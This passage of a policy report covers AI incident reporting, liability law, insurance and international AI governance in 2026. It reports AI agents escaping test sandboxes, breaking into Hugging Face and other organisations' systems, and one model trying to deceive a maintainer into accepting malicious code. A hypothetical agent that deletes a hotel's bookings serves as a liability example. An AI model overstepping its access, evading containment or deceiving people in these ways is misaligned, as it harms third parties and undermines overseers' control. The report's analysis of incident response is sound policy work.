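| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack |
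| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that includes the earlier warning signs |

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not yet know which model was behind it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, sooner than any of the deadlines above would have required. The damaging delay came earlier, inside the company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

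European officials had no early warning of the hack. 高 reports that Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office could not yet fine anyone for failing to report, because that power took effect twelve days after OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three in which Claude had reached the open internet, Fortune (2026) reported. Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Anthropic later counted four incidents, and a wider scan found no others as serious. Without OpenAI's announcement, these intrusions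 might have gone undetected for much longer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem in its own testing on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Before publishing its account, AISI told GitHub, the platform the model had used, about the incident and worked with it to notify the users involved.

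### What the reports revealed about causes

OpenAI and AISI both found that very hard tasks had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face hack, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. At AISI, a faulty prompt sometimes led an agent to believe it could not solve its task without breaking the rules. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs without it. But other testers can now check for impossible tasks and give models a safe way to stop.

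The reports contain less about managers' decisions. OpenAI gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access for an independent study of its agents' behaviour. The study covered only the 18 days from 26 June, so it left out the warning signs in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the incident. A regulator with the power to demand records would not have to accept such limits.

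### Near misses that escape the definitions

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Since nobody was hurt, only the law's deception category could have applied.

Lawyers and journalists disagree about how to read that category. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this exclusion may not apply, because it covers only tests designed to provoke the deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. They think the bigger obstacle is the requirement that the deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

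Other events fit the definitions even less well. The assessments below are a reading of the rules, and no court has ruled on them.

| Event | Reportable under the state definition? | Reportable under the EU Act or code? |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face hack | Probably not | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers testing |
| Mythos 5's attempt on the open-source project | Probably not, since it deceived a stranger and injured nobody | Probably not, since the attempt failed |
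| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | No | Yes, under the code |
| Agents using the internet without permission, before they harm anyone | Only if they deceive the developer and reveal a greater risk of catastrophe | Probably not |

A warning could have done the most good in late May, when the agents at OpenAI were using the internet without authorisation. The state definition also requires developers to classify an incident too early. They may not know whether it involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to help start that investigation.

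Arnold and Llerena would require short reports of a wider range of events, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking abilities and security failures. Developers would report most of these periodically, and only the most severe within days. This seems a better design, though it could produce more reports than a small agency can review. In Anthropic's wider scan, a first automated stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and a second stage found only the four incidents the company already knew about. A useful law would therefore have to make developers sort their own alerts, and give the agency enough technical staff to check how they did it.

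### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the AI Act covers agents that escaped during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks it is a stretch to say that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service.

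An unnamed Commission official said that the EU will not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell's argument about the wording seems stronger. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, which an accidental escape hardly resembles. The Commission could instead argue that the developers failed to assess their models' risks properly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg such a failure could count against developers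 even during internal research.

That argument would be easier to make about a model already on sale in the EU, because the provider's duties would already apply to it. One of the two models in the Hugging Face hack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan calls OpenAI's flagship. But OpenAI says the other, a research model it never meant to release, did most of the damage. The Commission may therefore have its weakest case against that model.

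Even if the Commission wins, the official's interpretation would leave a gap, because the AI Office could act only after an escaped model had affected the market, whereas laboratory safety rules apply before a virus gets out. The Office's first information requests did cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the Act's scientific panel in October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the exemption protects developers from having to answer, only the EU's legislators can close the gap.

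Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

### A register of plans for the next incident

Once an incident has been reported, people need to know what to do next. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how companies and governments would respond together when prevention fails. He calls this the coordination gap. A developer that prepares for a joint response bears most of the cost, but everyone benefits, so each developer is likely to do too little.

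Uncertainty about what others will do makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When participants did not know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they all preferred the cooperative outcome. AI companies similarly disagree about which risks are intolerable and cannot tell how their rivals would react to a warning.

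One proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, a public collection of emergency plans. An independent panel would choose possible emergencies, and a public authority would keep the list. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps. For instance, a cloud provider might plan to wait for a developer's request before shutting down a model, while the developer assumed that the provider would act without being asked.

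Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. Some details could stay confidential. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

The register might have shortened the Hugging Face incident by helping OpenAI connect its agents to the attack sooner. One plan would have let a company that found an unknown AI agent in its systems send traces of the attack to every frontier developer. Another would have given each developer a day to search its test records for a match. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. During that week, the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

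When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, their safety filters blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model instead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models. A filed plan could have arranged that access in advance.

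The other cases provide less support for the register. AISI contained its incident alone within about an hour. At Anthropic, nobody noticed the intrusions, so no plan would have come into effect. A register also couldn't have made OpenAI's staff recognise the importance of what they saw in May. OpenAI has since adopted its own if-then rule. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

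Mengesha recognises that companies might file impressive plans they could not carry out, or treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. The scenarios might also not cover the next emergency. Regular exercises could expose some of the plans that companies could not carry out, so they are at least as important as the plans.

### The price of candour

The companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 faced investigations and, in OpenAI's case, a lawsuit. A company that had never looked for incidents might have avoided these. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. A non-profit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, a suit OpenAI calls completely without merit. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic,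 according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

Suppose a developer finds an intrusion that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $50 million in legal fees, damages and lost business. If the developer keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it $200 million. The average cost of keeping quiet is therefore $20 million, less than half the cost of reporting. A fine of $1 million for failing to report, the most that California can impose, would add only $100,000 to that average. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the chance of discovery rises above about 25% or the cost of reporting falls below about $20 million.

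OpenAI's announcement in July is weak evidence that companies will be candid anyway, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, because the victims had noticed nothing.

Confidentiality gives companies that report incidents only a little protection. California keeps incident reports out of public records, but the section of its law reproduced by Counsel Stack lets the state share them with other agencies. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum standards for risk assessments so that companies cannot avoid reporting by not looking for risks. Aviation goes further by keeping some reports from the authority that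 imposes penalties.

Full immunity for companies that report promptly would go too far, because victims like Hugging Face may need the facts to claim compensation. A narrower rule would stop regulators and victims from using a company's report as evidence, unless the company filed it late. Both could still build a case from the company's records. Whistleblowers and audits would still be needed to make it more likely that someone discovers what a company has hidden.

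Some developers may now welcome a broader reporting duty. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If every frontier developer had to report the same events, a company that disclosed an incident would no longer draw scrutiny that its rivals avoided by not reporting theirs.

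## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, and can the risk be insured?

Even if an incident report explains what an AI system did, the victim usually has to sue for compensation unless the company responsible offers to settle.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an AI assistant controls the heating in Marta's house. During a hard frost it switches the boiler off, the pipes burst, and the water does €20,000 of damage. To win a negligence claim, Marta would have to show that a company owed her a duty of care and fell short of it, that this failure caused the damage, and that the law compensates for that kind of loss. In a product liability claim, she would usually have to prove a defect in the product rather than carelessness by the company.

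AI makes each step harder. The assistant may behave differently when an expert gives it the same instructions again, and the company may have replaced the model by then. Even the engineers who built the assistant may be unable to explain why it switched off the boiler. One bad decision doesn't prove a defect, because a reasonably safe assistant might still fail on one night in 100,000.

Several companies may share the blame. One might have trained the model, another built the assistant, a third made the boiler and a fourth supplied the weather data. Each can blame the others, and Marta cannot see the logs that would show who was at fault.

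The problem gets worse if someone else misused the system. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts are generally more willing to hold a company liable for someone else's crime if the company could have foreseen it, so such cases may depend on what the user told the chatbot.

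Together, these difficulties can make a claim not worth bringing. If Marta has a 70% chance of proving a defect and then a 60% chance of proving that it caused the damage, her overall chance is 42%, and her claim is worth €8,400 on average. If suing would cost her €10,000 that she could not recover, she would do better to pay for the repairs herself.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

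The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), should improve Marta's chances. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for the damage that defects cause. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

Marta must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her with the evidence. She might start with the boiler's record, which shows that the assistant sent the command to switch off. If the record makes her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, and to present it in a form she can understand. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

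If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also presumes a defect if Marta shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Burst pipes, for example, are typical when the heating fails in a frost.

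The directive also helps if technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure. If Marta then shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If the presumptions raised Marta's chances of establishing the defect to 85% and causation to 90%, her claim would be worth €15,300 on average, and suing would make sense.

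The directive lets victims choose which companies in the supply chain to sue. Marta could sue the company that made the assistant or put its name on it. She could also sue the model's developer if the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective. Each company found liable can owe her the full amount, and the companies can divide the bill among themselves later. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, she can instead sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

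### Updates, attackers and defences

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can often escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A software company cannot use this defence while it still controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control. It is liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. AI companies can usually change their models at any time, so they may stay responsible for as long as they offer those models.

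A company also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a third party who contributed to the damage. If a hacker switched off Marta's boiler through a security flaw that made the assistant defective, the company would owe her the full amount. But if a criminal tricked a reasonably safe chatbot, the victim would have no claim under the directive, because the chatbot was not defective.

The most important defence for AI developers may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under their control. A developer could argue that no existing test reveals everything a model might do. But the directive requires the company to show that the defect was undiscoverable, not merely that its own testers missed it. After the escapes of 2026, developers would struggle to argue that nobody could have known that agents might break out of a test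 environment.

Compliance with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. The company also cannot use contract terms to limit its liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer in the assistant's terms of service would not defeat Marta's claim.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. It also drops the old directive's €500 deduction for property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

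If an agent empties a customer's bank account, the customer has no claim under the directive, because losing money is not one of the listed kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this gap with companies' strict liability for injuries caused by agents they sell under their own brand. It reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves. Those customers could still sue the agent's seller for breach of contract or negligence.

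The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still responsible for that product.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A chatbot first sold in November 2026 could therefore cause harm a year later and still fall under the old rules. Lawyers will probably argue about how much an update must change a model before it counts as a new product.

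### Which countries are ready

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that most were far from ready.

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
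| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the official gazette published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria published a draft in October, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

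A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has put it into national law. If Marta's country missed the deadline, she would have to rely on its old law, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. She might also be able to sue the state for the delay.

The directive gives countries little freedom to change its rules, but some differences will remain. Finland will not let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, whereas Germany generally will. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. The law firm Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, so the courts may have to decide.

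### The liability law that Europe dropped

The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people and companies suing under national negligence rules, including for losses that product liability does not cover. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could often have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

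In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

The agent incidents of 2026 reopened the argument. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and said the new rules should also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

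Kokalari's reply does not fully answer the demand, because the AI Act lets regulators fine a developer but provides no compensation for the developer's victims. Not everyone in the centre-right group seems satisfied with the present rules either. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, a German member of the group, among those who see gaps in the legislation. The debate did not produce a bill, because only the Commission can formally propose one.

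### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American victims rely mainly on state law. They may claim that a product had a dangerous design or lacked a warning, or that a company was negligent or deceived its customers. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in a lawsuit Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She alleged that he had become addicted to a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional people.

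In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy, so Conway did not rule on whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

| Question | What the judge decided | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed | Whether the design was defective |
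| Is a chatbot's output protected speech? | She was "not prepared" to say so "at this stage", but the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech | Whether free-speech rights defeat the claims |
| Did the companies owe a duty of care? | Yes, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control | Whether they breached it |
| Could Google be liable? | Possibly, as the maker of a component and for aiding Character.AI | Whether Google had done what Garcia alleged |

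The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In July 2025 she refused to let the companies appeal early, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and several similar ones, without publishing the terms. No jury heard the evidence and no higher court reviewed the ruling, which does not bind other judges.

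In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the American law professor Eric Goldman criticised the ruling. He thinks that strings of words are obviously speech, whoever produces them, and that nobody can separate an app's design from what it expresses. His second point is stronger for a chatbot's flattery of its users, which is both a design choice and a way of speaking, than for a missing age check, which has little to do with what the chatbot says.

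Goldman also fears that developers who supply models to other companies could be liable for whatever those companies build. Developers might respond by not sharing their models. The EU's directive reduces this risk by requiring proof that the component itself was defective, and American courts could require the same.

Later defendants still dispute that product liability applies. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that, in another suit over a suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for such claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, describes a trend in the other direction, with courts extending their reasoning about social media design to chatbots.

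AI companies may also have less protection than social networks under Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots.

### What the suits against OpenAI allege

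Stan counted more than 20 pending lawsuits against OpenAI in June 2026. Florida had just become the first state to sue the company. The state's complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

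Four private individuals filed suits in San Francisco the same day. Their lawyers expect the suits to join earlier cases that California's courts are handling together. The day before, a mother had filed a proposed class action over children's data. All of these claims are allegations, and OpenAI can contest both the facts and the law.

The states' deception claims avoid some of the problems that families face, because a state trying to prove that OpenAI misled the public doesn't have to trace one person's death to a particular conversation. But a penalty for deception may go to the state instead of the people who were harmed, so the families may still need their own suits.

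### The push in the Senate

In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties proposed making developers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses the models. They argued this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability may be hard to apply to escaped agents, since prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew or intended.

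An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, focuses on compensation. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims and states sue over defective designs or missing warnings. Congress has not passed it. Bills still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

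### An agent that damages a stranger's systems

Suppose a travel agency buys an AI agent from a software company, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The agency tells the agent to find cheaper hotel rates. The agent guesses the password to a hotel's server and deletes the hotel's bookings. The hotel spends €50,000 restoring its systems and loses €350,000 in sales. An employee also loses family photos that were on the same server.

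In the EU, the employee could claim for the photos under the new directive, but the hotel could not claim for its €400,000 loss because it is a company rather than a person and used the data for work. The hotel also has no contract with any of the three businesses involved.

The hotel would have to rely on national negligence law, without the presumptions in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which could have helped it prove causation. The directive would probably not have given the hotel a right to evidence, because an agent that looks for hotel rates is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

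In the United States, the hotel could sue for negligence or a defective product, but many states restrict claims for financial losses when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The hotel would have to argue that deleted data counts as damaged property, and courts have disagreed about that. Federal computer crime law also lets some victims sue, but it generally requires that somebody broke in intentionally or knowingly, and nobody at the travel agency asked for a break-in.

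| Defendant | The hotel's best argument | The likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | It let the agent act without supervision | It gave a lawful instruction and could not have foreseen a break-in |
| Software company | It put no limits on which systems the agent could enter | The model behaved in a way that its developer had not disclosed |
| Model developer | It knew that its models sometimes break into systems | The software company chose the agent's tools and permissions |

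The hotel cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn that an agent's independence can shield everyone involved from liability, because a general instruction is weak evidence of what the user knew or intended. They suggest that courts examine how the agent pursued its goal, what it could predict and which safeguards it had, and then trace these features to the people who chose them.

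That would help the hotel if the agent's records showed, for instance, that the software company had switched off a warning about unauthorised access, but it would help less if nobody had kept records. Since the Hugging Face hack, though, a developer can no longer plausibly call such a break-in unforeseeable, so the hotel's negligence claim would be stronger than a year earlier.

If the agent had instead escaped from the developer's own test, the hotel would have only one company to sue and could more easily show who was responsible. The directive would still not cover the hotel's losses. Even the employee's claim might fail, because the developer could argue that it had never put the model on the market or into service. Van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing is meant for this kind of case.

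### How an insurer could reward safety

The travel agency might not have €400,000, and a frontier developer could cause far more harm than it could pay for. Insurance can make more money available to victims, and it can also encourage companies to be careful if the insurer can tell which ones are.

Suppose a company that sells AI agents has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. The expected loss is $2 million, and an insurer that adds 30% for costs and profit would charge $2.6 million. Better monitoring would cost the company $500,000 a year and halve the risk. If the insurer can verify the monitoring, it can cut the premium to $1.3 million, and the company saves $800,000 a year after paying for the monitoring.

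But if the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same premium. With equal numbers of each, that would be $1.95 million. A company that paid for monitoring would get no discount, so insurance would give it no reason to be careful.

Insurers can get the missing information through inspection. An insurer could test an agent by attacking it before covering it, and repeat the test each year. It could also make certain precautions a condition of the policy, such as keeping logs, limiting which systems an agent can enter and giving staff a way to stop it. A company that broke these conditions might lose its cover, which could leave its victims unpaid. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring the insurer to pay the victims and then recover the money from the company.

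Neither the EU's directive nor the main American state laws on frontier AI require developers to buy insurance. The Commission must review the availability of product liability insurance when it evaluates the directive in 2030.

### Exclusions and new policies

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover some AI claims by accident. Insurers have begun to change this. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can use them to remove cover for related injuries and damage from a business's general liability policy. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI in some types of professional and management cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies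 with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

Insurers worry especially about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, an insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never face more than 25. But if the businesses all use the same model and one flaw could affect them all, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but a single bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

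Other firms now sell insurance for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in San Francisco, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular testing. These policies mostly suit businesses that use or sell AI products, and their payout limits are far smaller than the harm a frontier model might do.

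Even the largest developers have found it hard to buy enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, which suggests that a single claim could exceed such a policy.

The new EU rules may also expose businesses to liabilities that their existing policies do not cover, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers. The warning is plausible, although brokers have an interest in selling more insurance. Reed Smith also advises companies to check whether their policies cover lost data and psychological harm.

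### Why insurers often regulate poorly

In a 2022 article on insurance in general, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz concluded that insurers are good at spreading the cost of losses but usually do much less to prevent them than enthusiasts claim. Insurance can even make losses more likely, since a company that does not have to pay for an accident has less reason to avoid it. These limits matter for AI because some scholars hope that insurers will act as its private regulators.

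Safety research is expensive for an insurer and easy for its competitors to copy. If one insurer spent $10 million finding out which safeguards stop AI agents from escaping, its competitors could soon demand the same safeguards without paying for the research. An insurer that imposes strict conditions may also lose customers to one with looser conditions. And insurers can make money without the industry becoming safer, as long as their premiums cover the claims.

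Insurance for company directors shows how little insurers may do in practice. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that business and reported in 2010 that insurers hardly monitored the companies they covered, even though a scandal could cost them millions. Police insurance is a more hopeful example. John Rappaport found in 2017 that insurers of American police departments often pressed them to improve their training and their rules on the use of force. Those insurers had many past claims to learn from and knew which practices tended to cause them.

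AI insurers are likely to do best where they can learn from past claims. They can learn which permissions an AI agent doing office work should not have, and they can require backups that make a break-in cheaper to repair and logs that make it easier to prove. They will have much less evidence for judging whether a new frontier model could cause a catastrophe, because there are no past claims from such an event. The first such claim could also cost more than everything the insurer owns.

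## What can governments do together that none can do alone?

National laws generally apply only within a country's borders, while AI models and the companies that build them can move between countries. A developer that dislikes one country's rules can train its next model in another. Someone in Brazil can download a model from China and use it to attack a hospital in Spain. A government that slows its own developers may fear that a rival country's will overtake them.

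These problems call for different kinds of cooperation. A warning about a dangerous model helps the country that receives it, even if no other country acts. A common minimum standard gives developers less reason to relocate, but only if most of the places they might go adopt it. Restraint is hardest, because a government that holds back takes a risk unless it can confirm that its rivals are holding back too. By December 2026, governments had made far more progress on sharing information than on restraint.

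### Seven jobs for international bodies

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, each with its own function. The table matches these models to existing arrangements for advanced AI.

| Function | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel |
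| Building political consensus and setting norms | The UN's Global Dialogue, the G7, AI summits and the Paris Call |
| Coordinating policy and regulation | Partly the network of testing institutes and the Council of Europe's convention |
| Enforcing standards or restrictions | No global body; the EU enforces its own law within its market |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | No global body; a US-China channel covers two countries |
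| Joint research | Small joint tests by the network of institutes |
| Distributing benefits or access | UN efforts to build skills and capacity in poorer countries |

The review also explains that new bodies are rare because governments have tended to stretch existing rules and institutions to cover new problems and because the United States has moved towards agreements that do not bind it.

### A shared account of the evidence

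The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, compared it to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations back the report. Over 30 experts write it, and hundreds of others review it.

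Clare said that risks that were theoretical a year or two earlier were now causing real harm, but that safeguards on the latest models had improved. At the start of 2025, British government testers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to reveal many kinds of harmful information. In early 2026, they needed seven to ten hours with the latest models. Companies behind the frontier applied such safeguards much less consistently. Governments could use these findings to decide where to send inspectors, but the report leaves that choice to them.

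In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the 40-member panel that later published the brief on the Hugging Face hack. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. All UN members can take part, including the many countries that use advanced models but have no frontier developers.

Some scholars doubt that AI is ready for a body like the IPCC. *International AI Institutions* cites one who points out that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international assessments, and others who note that researchers often cannot get the data they need to study digital technology. An expert panel can learn little about an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies.

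Speed is another difficulty. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out months before the Hugging Face hack, and the UN panel published its brief about two months after OpenAI announced its involvement. A brief that arrives two months later may still inform a new law, but it is far too late to serve as a warning.

### The network of testing institutes

Ten governments' testing bodies have formed a network to compare their methods. China is not a member. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

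The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024. After talks in San Diego in late 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing.

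For their first joint test, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They gave it harmless tasks: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension questions and a general knowledge test in several languages. The institutes wanted to see how their methods affected the scores, so they met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

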